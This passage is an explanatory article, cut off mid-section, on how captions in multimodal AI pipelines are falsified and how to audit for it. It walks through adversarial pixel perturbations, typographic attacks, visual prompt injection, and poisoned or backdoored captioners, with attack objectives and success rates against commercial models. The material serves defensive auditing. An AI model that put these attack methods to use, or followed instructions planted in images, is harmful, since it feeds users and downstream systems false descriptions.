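# Manipulated image captions and descriptions in multimodal AI: how they are produced, what they affect and how to audit for them

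## How image captions are made and used, and where they can be altered

An image caption is text attached to an image that describes what the image shows. A person or a computer model can write one, and a longer caption is usually called a description. Many AI systems turn images into captions, then search the captions, reason from them or use them as training data. A manipulated caption is one that someone has deliberately made false by altering the image, the stored text or the model that writes captions. The image can look normal in all three cases, and a later step that uses only the text can't check the caption against the image.

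Systems convert images to text because good text-search tools already exist. *Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG* (2026), a survey of search over documents full of charts and tables, describes a common workflow in which a system converts every image into text and then indexes it like any other text. In the studies it covers, a better caption-writing model improved both the search results and the answers, even when the search model stayed the same. Because such systems depend heavily on captions, a false caption can do a lot of damage.

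### One photograph from web page to answer

Suppose a property company puts a photograph on its web page. The photograph shows a red fire extinguisher on a bracket beside a grey door, with a paper tag that reads "Inspected March 2026".

The page's author can add alt text to the image in the page's code. Screen readers speak this text aloud to blind visitors, and data scrapers (programs that collect material from the web) copy it along with the image. Honest alt text need not match the picture literally. WHATWG (2025), the group that maintains the HTML standard for web pages, tells authors to write a replacement for the image, not a description of it. If the photograph is the only content of a link, its alt text should give the link's purpose, so "Fire safety records" would be correct although it mentions no extinguisher. Alt text is also often missing or careless. WebAIM (2025), an organisation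 that works on web accessibility, examined a million home pages and found that 18.5% of the images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had a file name, a word such as "graphic", or a repetition of nearby text. A mismatch between alt text and picture is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

To build LAION-5B, a public training set, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched a web archive for images with alt text and kept 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Its files list only each image's address and text, so anyone who uses the files has to download the images and gets whatever each address holds that day.

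A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. An image encoder is the part of a model that turns this grid into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that the rest of the model uses. A text encoder does the same for words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, moved the embeddings of each true pair closer together, and pushed apart those of the wrong combinations, of which there were about a billion. After enough steps, similar content has similar embeddings, whether it is an image or text.

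CLIP similarity is a score of how well an image and a text match, computed from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each one. It is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their magnitudes.

similarity = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses three to show the arithmetic. The photograph's embedding is v = (1, 2, 2), with length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The caption "a red fire extinguisher beside a door" has the embedding c = (6, −2, 3), with length 7. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 6 − 4 + 6 = 8. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 3 × 7 = 21, gives a similarity of about 0.38. The caption "a bicycle leaning on a fence" has the embedding (6, 2, −3), also with length 7. Its sum is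 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, and its similarity is 4/21, or about 0.19.

A score of 0.38 is high for a real pair. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) found in *CLIPScore* that scores generally ran from about zero to about 0.4, and they multiplied them by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. A caption that scores 0.38 would score 0.95 on their scale, so an auditor has to know which scale a tool reports. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped every English pair that scored below 0.28 on the original scale, a rule that would keep the extinguisher caption and discard the bicycle one.

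CLIP scores are good for detecting captions about the wrong subject but much worse for detecting wrong details. Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies in which one noun phrase had been swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIP scored the true caption higher in 87.2% of pairs. But an auditor seldom has the true caption for comparison. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) scored sentences one at a time, using errors that modern captioning models had actually made. They measured how often a correct sentence scored higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give a result of 50. TripletCLIP, a variant of CLIP trained to notice how the parts of a scene fit together, averaged 52.

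A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. In a pipeline, the model that writes captions is called the captioner. It receives a photograph through its image encoder, along with a written instruction, and generates the caption one word or part of a word at a time. The instruction largely determines what the caption includes. *Reasoning-Augmented Representations for Multimodal Retrieval* (2026) instructs the captioner to describe the main object first, then colours, materials, visible text and logos, all within 100 words. The resulting caption might be "Red fire extinguisher on wall bracket beside grey door, tag reads Inspected March 2026".

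The pipeline then stores the caption and adds it to a search index. Microsoft's Azure AI Search, for example, extracts the images and text from each document, has a language model describe every image, computes embeddings for the descriptions and the surrounding text, and puts everything into one index. Microsoft lists as an advantage that the answering model can quote the stored captions verbatim, but this also means that a false caption can reach the user unchanged. The service can also skip the captions and index embeddings of the images directly. Microsoft suggests this for product photos and artwork, and recommends captions for diagrams and flow charts.

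A tenant now asks the company's assistant when somebody last inspected the extinguisher by the grey door. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it first fetches relevant items from a store and then gives them to a model that writes the answer. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, write the two steps as

Z = R(q, D), a = M(q, Z)

where the retriever R picks the items Z from the store D for the question q, and the model M produces the answer a from the question and those items. The retriever may match the question against captions or against the images themselves. If Z holds the caption, the answer "March 2026" comes from the caption, and the model may never receive the photograph at all.

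Captions can also be used as training data. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) found that developers of image generators have largely replaced alt text with captions from vision-language models.

### Four points of alteration

An attacker can falsify the description at four points along this path. The points differ in who can access them and in what a person would notice after an attacker changes the description there.

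| Point | Who can usually write there | What a person looking at the image notices |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Anyone who supplies images: page owners, sellers, users who upload files, whoever controls the image's address | Usually nothing, sometimes a faint grain |
| Words visible in the image | Image suppliers, and anyone who can put a sign, sticker or label in front of the camera | The words, if they are large and clear enough |
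| Stored caption text | Authors of alt text, contributors to a dataset, staff and programs with write access to the index | Nothing, until they read the caption next to the image |
| The captioner's training data | People who publish material that scrapers collect, suppliers of datasets and ready-made models | Nothing, or an ordinary-looking mark or object |

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image's pixels that changes a model's output but is almost invisible to people. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. With a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Wu and colleagues used such perturbations to make captioners describe photographs of statues as cats. When the attacker could inspect the model, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce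 the attacker's intended result under a stated rule for counting success, was above 70% on each of three openly available captioners. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on models they hold and then uses it on a model they cannot inspect. With this method, Wu and colleagues reached a success rate of over 73% against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft. They also found that simple image transformations disrupt most of these perturbations, but that an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can survive them.

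Ordinary photo editing also changes pixels, but it makes the picture itself false, while the caption may stay true. Liang and colleagues edited one relevant detail in each image and left the rest alone. A model asked for a general caption of a rooster attends to the whole bird. If it is asked how many toes the rooster has, it attends to the foot, which may have been edited. Comparing such an image with its caption doesn't reveal the edit, because the two still agree. A person would also see a plausible photograph and would need the original to find the change.

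Someone can alter a caption without any computation by placing text in the scene. If they hung a new tag on the extinguisher with the date November 2026, the captioner would copy that date into the index. The caption would match the picture but be wrong about the extinguisher. A person looking at the photograph would see the tag but probably not find it suspicious. Text in an image can also name an object that is not there or give the model an instruction, which may distort the description of everything else. *Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG* points out that charts and slides carry much of their meaning in words, so turning off text reading is rarely an option.

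An attacker who can edit the stored caption does not need to change the image. Liang and colleagues list earlier attacks on RAG systems that insert an image with false text beside it, and one that poisons only the metadata. These are forms of data poisoning, which means placing false or altered items in data that a model will learn from or retrieve. If the pipeline writes its own caption after the image arrives, the new caption replaces any false text that came with it, as Wu and colleagues observe of training pipelines. But an edit made after captioning stays in the index until someone compares the caption with the image.

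Data poisoning can also affect the captioner itself, through the image-caption pairs it is trained on. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored captioner might describe thousands of photographs correctly but report an empty bracket whenever a certain blue sticker is in view. In that case the photograph is genuine, nobody has edited the index, and the stored text is exactly what the captioner produced, so the evidence lies in the model and its training data. That data may include billions of pairs that no person has read. Filtering by CLIP similarity removes the most obvious mismatches, but a poisoned pair that is wrong in only one detail can pass.

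### Manipulation and ordinary error

Captioners also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Researchers call a statement that misrepresents the image a hallucination. Manipulation differs in that somebody changed an image, a text or a training set to make the description false.

Hallucinations are common even in good captioners. Saito and colleagues had people check more than 100,000 sentences against the images they described. GPT-5 was wrong in 6.5% of its sentences, Gemini-3-Pro in 7.6%, and the older ShareGPT captioner in 26.6%. GPT-5 wrote about 4.5 sentences per image, so it wrote nearly three false sentences for every ten images. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but stronger captioners made subtler errors that were harder to detect.

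The errors fall into eight types: a wrong object, attribute, number, text, relation, location or direction, and the invention of something absent from the image. An attacker might want to cause any of them. If the index describes the extinguisher's tag as blank, the captioner may have misread small print, or somebody may have perturbed the pixels, edited the record or planted a backdoor. The wording is the same in every case, so an auditor cannot identify the cause from the caption alone.

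A hypothetical example shows how much more likely a wrong caption is to come from ordinary error than from an attack. Suppose an attacker alters ten of 10,000 images and the attack succeeds on seven. If 5% of the other captions contain ordinary mistakes, that adds about 500 wrong captions, so a wrong caption picked at random has about a 1.4% chance of being the attacker's work. A check for altered images faces the same imbalance. With a false positive rate (the share of unaltered images it wrongly flags) of 2%, it would flag about 200 unaltered images and at most the ten altered ones.

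Reading a caption for anything odd does not help much. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images and measured the probability a language model assigned to each sentence. The false sentences were more probable than the true ones. Having a model check the caption against the image works better, unless the same model wrote the caption. Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector on average, at 79.8 on a scale where guessing earns 50, but scored only 54.2 on its own captions. No other detector scored above 62.2 on those captions.

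An auditor can distinguish manipulation from error using evidence beyond the single caption, such as an earlier copy of the image, a log of edits to the index, or the captioner's behaviour over many pictures. If every photograph from one supplier gains the same false claim, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the repetition does not prove manipulation because ordinary errors also have patterns. In the study by Saito and colleagues, for example, captioners made more mistakes on illustrations and images of text than on buildings or scenery. The study's human checkers could also mark a sentence "unknown" when the image could not settle whether it was true. Auditors need that third label too, so that they do not count unverifiable captions as false.

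### What an auditor asks before testing

The answers to four questions determine which tests are worth running. These answers should come from the system's configuration and logs where possible, since the people who run a pipeline may not know every way data can enter it.

1. Who supplies the images? The auditor lists every source, including web addresses from which the system downloads again later. Public uploads expose the pixels and the visible words to anybody. A company's own cameras are safer as to pixels, but a passer-by can still hold up a sign.

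2. Who supplies the text? An index may mix alt text, captions by staff and captions by a model, and each has its own authors and its own honest faults. The auditor needs to know whether the system overwrites incoming captions, who can edit them afterwards, and whether anything records the edit.

3. Which model writes the captions? This means the exact version, the instruction it receives, where the operator obtained it and what is known of its training data. If the model is public, an attacker can compute perturbations on it directly. If it is closed, they depend on transfer. Old entries may come from an earlier captioner, so the date of each caption belongs in the record.

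4. Does the final model receive the caption, the image or both? In *BRIDGE* (2026), a system for searching text with an image and a question, GPT-4o describes the image, a second model condenses the question and the description into a short query, and everything after that runs on text. A false description there has no later chance of correction from the pixels. The systems that Liang and colleagues attacked do the reverse at the last step: captions may help to find an image, but the answering model gets only the image. A false caption can then bring up the wrong picture or hide the right one, though it cannot supply the wording of the answer. Where the model receives both, the auditor has to test which one prevails when they disagree.

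## Testing whether small pixel changes alter the description

Any system that captions images from outsiders may receive one with altered pixels. To test whether such changes affect the caption, an auditor gives the captioner an ordinary photograph and a copy with an adversarial perturbation, then compares the two captions. The strongest attacks published in 2026 made recent commercial models describe a different scene, chosen by the attacker, in about half to four-fifths of cases. The rate varies with the attack, the model and the rule for counting a success, so auditors have to measure it on their own system.

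### How a small change produces a different caption

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. A change of 16 steps in one of them has almost no effect on an image encoder's output, but 150,000 such changes can have a large effect if they all shift the output in the same direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015).

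Suppose a simplified encoder computes one entry of the embedding by multiplying each colour value by either +0.0001 or −0.0001 and adding up the results. If an attacker moves every value by 16 steps in the direction that raises the sum, the entry rises by about 241. If the attacker instead moves each value up or down by 16 steps at random, most of the changes cancel out and the entry typically moves by about 0.6. Both altered photographs stay within the same perturbation budget and look slightly grainy at most to a person. Real encoders are much more complicated, but calculated changes add up in them too, while random ones mostly cancel.

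If the encoder's output for a photograph of a fire extinguisher resembles its output for one of a bicycle, the captioner will write a fluent, sensible caption about a bicycle.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues used this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). The attacker picks a target image that shows what the false caption should describe. They then search for a perturbation that brings the embedding of the altered photograph as close as possible to the embedding of the target. With cosine similarity as the measure of closeness, the objective is

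minimise 1 − cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here f is the image encoder, x the original photograph, t the target image and δ the perturbation. The condition on the right keeps each value δᵢ within the budget ε. Researchers call this method feature matching.

The extinguisher photograph again has the invented embedding (1, 2, 2). If a photograph of a bicycle has the same embedding as the bicycle caption, (6, 2, −3), the similarity between the two photographs is 0.19, so the attacker starts at a distance of 0.81. If the perturbation moves the extinguisher photograph's embedding to (5, 2, −2), the similarity rises to 0.995 and the distance falls to 0.005, although the image still shows an extinguisher.

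Commercial providers keep their encoders private, so the attacker depends on transfer from public ones. A perturbation that fits one encoder very closely often relies on peculiarities of that encoder and fails on others. Attackers therefore use an ensemble, which means that they minimise the sum of the distances over several encoders at once:

minimise Σₘ wₘ [ 1 − cos( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t) ) ], with the same limit on δ

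The weights wₘ set how much each encoder contributes. A perturbation that works on all the encoders has to rely on features they share, and an unknown encoder trained on similar photographs probably shares those features too.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured how much the ensemble affects an attack's success rate. (MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) When they reduced the ensemble in their attack, FRA-Attack, from three versions of CLIP to one, the success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

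### Attacks from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues showed that feature matching on public encoders could mislead open models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. When Yuan and colleagues reran the attack on recent commercial models with 100 image pairs, it succeeded once on GPT-5.2 and never on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash.

In March 2025 Li, Zhao and colleagues published M-Attack, which compares both the whole altered photograph and parts of it with the target. They reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Most later attacks build on this method. M-Attack is now fairly weak. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it succeeded 23.4% of the time on GPT-5.4, about half the rate of their own attack.

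An auditor who had tested GPT-5.4 only with the 2023 attack would have recorded no successes and might have called the captioner safe.

### Results on commercial models in 2026

Three tests from 2026 have nearly the same design. The researchers took 1,000 everyday photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and paired each with a random target photograph from MSCOCO, a public image collection. They altered each original to resemble its target, within a pixel-change budget of 16, and asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target. A judge model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the score was about 0.5 or higher.

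Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, is designed to survive changes in brightness and colour. In August 2026 they ran it on three variants of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the prompt "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words". The attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, compared with 75.0% in their earlier tests on six slightly older commercial models.

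The other two tests are of FRA-Attack and PRAF-Attack. The test of FRA-Attack used the prompt "Describe this image". *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which also matches the intermediate results inside the encoders. The prompt for PRAF-Attack asked for one sentence of at most 20 words.

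| Attack | OpenAI models | Anthropic models | Google models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAU-FOA, August 2026 (Jia and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna 55.7%, GPT-5.6 Terra 59.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4% | Claude Opus 5 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2% |
| IAU-FOA, older models (Jia and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 67.2%, GPT-5.5 69.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 82.2% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 78.9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 77.6% |
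| PRAF-Attack (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o 92.5%, GPT-5.4 60.8% | Claude 4.6 69.2%, Claude 4.7 76.5% | Gemini 2.5 81.3%, Gemini 3.1 70.2% |
| FRA-Attack (Yuan and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 46.9%, GPT-5.4 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 76.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8% |

Newer models are not reliably more resistant to these attacks, so an operator cannot assume that upgrading the captioner has solved the problem. GPT-5.4 resisted PRAF-Attack much better than GPT-4o did, but Claude 4.7 did worse than Claude 4.6. Under IAU-FOA, the GPT-5.6 variants did better than GPT-5.5, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

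The success rate depends as much on the attack as on the model. On GPT-5.4, the three attacks succeeded in 44.5%, 60.8% and 67.2% of cases. Jia and colleagues also ran two attacks from early 2026 on GPT-5.6 Luna. These succeeded in 24.5% and 25.0% of cases, less than half of IAU-FOA's rate.

The attacks do not need the original and target photographs to show similar scenes. In the tests of IAU-FOA on the six older commercial models, the average CLIP similarity between the two photographs was nearly the same where the attack succeeded (0.475) and where it failed (0.466). The attacks also take little computing time. Wang and colleagues needed about 109 seconds per image on data-centre hardware.

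A smaller budget makes the attack much weaker. Yuan and colleagues tested different budgets on 100 pairs. The average success rate across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 4.0% with a budget of 4, 28.3% with 8, 60.0% with 16 and 80.0% with 32. They consider 32 well above the point at which people notice the change. The usual budget of 16 is a convention and does not guarantee that the change is invisible. Jia and colleagues measured the visual quality of only three of their altered images, which averaged 0.77 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. A careful viewer might therefore notice some grain, especially in a plain area such as a wall or a sky.

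### One perturbation for many images

In all three tests, the researchers computed a separate perturbation for each photograph. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a single perturbation that would make any photograph look like a given target to the model. For each of 100 target images, they computed a perturbation from 20 photographs and added it to 30 others.

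On these new photographs, the attack succeeded in 61.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with a Claude model whose version is not in the results table. M-Attack makes its perturbations for particular photographs. When the researchers added those perturbations to new photographs, the attack succeeded in at most 3.4% of cases with each model.

These rates are not comparable with those in the table above, because Lu and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. The descriptions were often only loosely related to the target. For GPT-4o, the average similarity was 0.27. Of its descriptions, 52.0% contained at least one of the target's three keywords, but only 9.9% contained all three.

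A universal perturbation reduces the computation needed for a large attack, because an attacker can compute it once and add it to thousands of uploads. It also leaves more evidence, since every altered image contains the same pattern.

### How the counting rule changes the result

All three tests with 1,000 pairs gave the judge nearly the same scoring instructions. A score from 0.3 to 0.5 means two descriptions are related but not very similar. A score from 0.5 to 0.7 means they have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack details, and 1.0 means they are nearly identical in meaning. The instructions also tell the judge to ignore fine details. A success at 0.5 therefore means roughly that the model named the target's main subject.

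Yuan and colleagues scored the same descriptions against four thresholds. They also tested three models in their reasoning modes, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 72.9% | 46.1% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
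| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 92.7% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 79.7% | 51.0% | 34.8% | 4.6% |

The same attack on GPT-5.4 can have a success rate of 75% or 4%, depending on the threshold. The average rate across the six models without reasoning is 85% at the lowest threshold, 60% at 0.5 and 7% at the highest.

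The low figures at 0.9 suggest that attackers have much less control over the exact wording than over the subject. Getting a model to describe a photograph of an extinguisher as a photograph of a bicycle seems fairly easy, but these tests do not measure how often an attacker could change only the date on the extinguisher's tag. The low figures do not mean that the models described the photographs correctly. A description can miss the threshold because it adds a detail to the target scene, mixes the two scenes or describes something else entirely. Even two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph may not reach 0.9.

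The threshold probably also explains some conflicting results for M-Attack. Lu and colleagues counted scores above 0.3 as successes and found that the attack succeeded on GPT-4o in 91.2% of cases, close to the figure its developers published. Wang and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 and found a success rate of 68.1%. The two teams used different sets of image pairs, so the threshold may not account for the whole gap.

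Reasoning modes did not help. At the 0.5 threshold, the attack's success rate rose by 1.6 points on GPT-5.4, fell by 2.8 on Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 0.2 on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues report that their results vary by two or three points between repeated runs, so none of these differences means much. They explain that the perturbation corrupts what the model perceives before any reasoning starts, so more reasoning leads to the same false description.

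Results for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, show why a test needs a baseline. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks that almost never worked on other models. On Gemma, they scored above 0.3 in 54% to 68% of cases and above 0.9 in 4% to 10%. The 2023 attack by Zhao and colleagues scored above 0.9 in 10% of cases, slightly more than FRA-Attack's 9.5%. When the weakest attack does as well as the strongest, something other than the attack may be producing the matches. The researchers could have checked this by scoring descriptions of the unaltered photographs against the targets as a baseline.

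### A test protocol

The auditor runs the test on a copy of the pipeline so that no false captions enter the live index. The sample should be a random selection of the images the system handles. The published tests used everyday photographs, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their method is not designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text. Results could be very different for a store of charts and scanned forms.

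A sample of 100 images gives only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate will usually fall within about 10 points of it, or within about 3 points with 1,000 images. Jia and colleagues found an average success rate of 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs, and 75.0% on the same models with 1,000. The smaller sample may also have been favoured because they chose the attack's settings in 100-pair runs.

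Before creating any altered images, the auditor writes down what will count as a success. The auditor needs to judge separately whether the caption describes the attacker's target and whether it still describes the real image. The published rates measure only the first. A caption such as "blurred coloured shapes" is a failure for the attacker, but it still makes the extinguisher impossible to find by search.

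For the first question, the rule has to specify the judge model, its version, its instructions and the threshold, including whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. Jia and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, but Yuan and colleagues do not. Many scores lie close to 0.5. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the success rate fell by 11 to 23 points, depending on the model. It is best to fix one threshold for the main result and report results at other thresholds beside it.

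For the second question, the auditor lists the facts that matter for the system's purpose, such as the object, its condition and the date on its tag. People who don't know which images were altered then mark each fact as true, false or impossible to tell. A judge model with the published instructions would be a poor substitute because it ignores fine details and might treat "March 2026" and "November 2026" as the same.

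The captioner then describes three versions of each image. The unaltered image gives the clean baseline, which includes ordinary captioning errors and chance matches with the target. A copy with random noise shows the effect of graininess alone. The noise must be as strong as the perturbation, which the auditor can ensure by shuffling the perturbation's pixel changes to random positions. The third version contains the real perturbation. The auditor also has the captioner describe each target image twice and scores the two descriptions against each other. If only 30% of these pairs score above 0.9, an attack that reaches 12% at that threshold is more serious than that figure alone suggests.

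Neither Jia and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report a random-noise control, but the weak attacks in their comparisons partly substitute for one. Jia and colleagues ran a 2025 attack with the same budget of 16 on the six older commercial models, and it succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. A change of that size therefore seldom leads a model to the target by accident. It could still make the caption less accurate, which only a noise control would reveal.

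The table gives invented results for 500 images to show how to read the three conditions together.

| Images given to the captioner | Caption matches the target | Caption gets the main object wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 (1%) | 20 (4%) |
| With random noise | 6 (1.2%) | 35 (7%) |
| With the perturbation | 210 (42%) | 300 (60%) |

Noise alone causes a few extra errors and almost no matches with the target, so the calculated pattern causes nearly all of the effect. A test that counted only matches would have missed the 90 cases in which the caption was wrong but didn't match the target. Because all three conditions use the same images, the auditor can also compare the results image by image and count the captions that were right with noise but wrong with the calculated pattern.

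The test should use the system's own captioning instruction and several others, including one that asks about specific details. The published prompts differed mainly in the length they allowed, which seems to have had little effect. Three teams ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 with three different prompts and found success rates of 21.9%, 23.0% and 23.4%, although their runs also varied in other ways. All of these prompts asked for a general description. Yuan and colleagues did not test questions about an image, so their figures may not apply to a captioner that has to report colours, serial numbers or visible text. Captions can also change from one run to the next, so the auditor should caption each image more than once.

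Testers should submit altered images at the point where an outsider's images would enter the pipeline, so that they go through the same resizing and compression. Jia and colleagues started from images of 224 by 224 pixels, as did Yuan and colleagues. A phone photograph is many times larger, and shrinking it blends neighbouring pixels, which may weaken a perturbation.

Compression alone offers little protection. After ordinary JPEG compression, the average success rate of IAU-FOA on the six older commercial models fell only from 85.5% to 80.3%. FRA-Attack still succeeded in 48% of cases on GPT-5.4, 80% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% on Gemini 3 Flash, about the same as without compression. Cropping away the edges did not reduce its success either, but a slight blur lowered the rates to 3%, 29% and 22%. Each of these results comes from 100 pairs. Because a single processing step can change the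 outcome this much, a caption that changes after a slight blur can be a sign of tampering.

Adaptive attacks can survive such processing, so if the operator relies on a processing step for protection, the auditor should also commission an adaptive attack against that step. The test record should name the attack, the budget, the exact captioner version and the date. The operator should repeat the test after changing the captioner or the image processing, and whenever researchers publish a clearly stronger attack.

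## Testing whether words inside an image alter the description

Words in an image can also make its caption false. If someone sticks a label reading "bicycle" on a fire extinguisher, the captioning model may describe a bicycle. This is a typographic attack, in which a model mistakes a written label for the object it names. In a visual prompt injection, the model follows an instruction written in the image, such as one to leave the extinguisher out of the description. Auditors should measure the two failures separately because a model can be prone to one but not the other.

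The caption "red fire extinguisher with a sticker that reads 'bicycle'" shows neither failure because it correctly identifies "bicycle" as text on the sticker.

### Why reading exposes a model to both failures

In 2021, Goh and colleagues put a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) connects such results with a 2022 study by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, which found that CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts. CLIP learned from web images, where a word on a package or sign often names the thing in the picture, so the word was probably good evidence of the object during training. Developers have since deliberately trained VLMs to read text, but reading a word correctly doesn't show whether it accurately describes the scene.

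Models learn to follow instructions in a later stage of training, almost entirely from typed examples, but they also follow instructions written in images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models harmless instructions, such as to answer in French. The models followed an instruction almost every time, whether typed or written in an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in the image, the models followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often, depending on the model. A typed captioning instruction therefore gives some protection against text in the image.

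More training can weaken that protection. After the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions rendered as images, attacks written in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. Training a model to work from screenshots could have the same effect, so an upgraded captioner needs a new test.

### How often models misread text

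The *SCAM* (2025) dataset contains photographs of objects beside a misleading handwritten word, the same scenes without the word, and versions with the word added digitally. Because the images otherwise match, any difference in accuracy comes from the word. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% across the 99 models tested on SCAM. Digital words had nearly the same effect as handwritten ones, so an auditor can add text with software.

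Lu, Yin and Huang tested four models on SCAM and two harder sets. In one, SceneTAP, a planning program chose text and positions that suited each scene. In the other, a VLM wrote misleading text for each image. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly with the misleading text present.

| Model | Handwritten word (SCAM) | Text fitted to the scene (SceneTAP) | Text written by a VLM |
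|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

Some of the wrong answers are ordinary errors, and the sets differ in difficulty even without an attack. Still, an auditor who tested only single handwritten words would have found GPT-4.1-mini almost immune.

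The meaning of the words affects accuracy much more than their appearance does. On a sample of 600 images, two of the open models averaged 88.9% accuracy without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or replacing it with something meaningless or neutral raised accuracy to 86.6%.

Misleading text in an image can also make models answer questions about it incorrectly. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, showed four models 100 surgical video clips and asked questions such as whether a needle was visible. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout a clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

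A follow-up test on bleeding used false statements as the text, so it measured misreading, although the paper calls it prompt injection. Qwen's accuracy fell from 100% to 42% when the text denied visible bleeding, and from 70% to 3% when the text claimed bleeding that wasn't there. A less conspicuous false line, styled like device information, misled o4-mini-high as often as the standard overlay did, though it had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen but made o4-mini-high worse. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten clips.

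### How often models obey text

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether models would follow an attacker's written instruction to report that the organ in an image looked healthy. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides, three of each. The researchers typed a request to describe the image and placed the attacker's instruction in that request, in the image or in another image sent just before it. A physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

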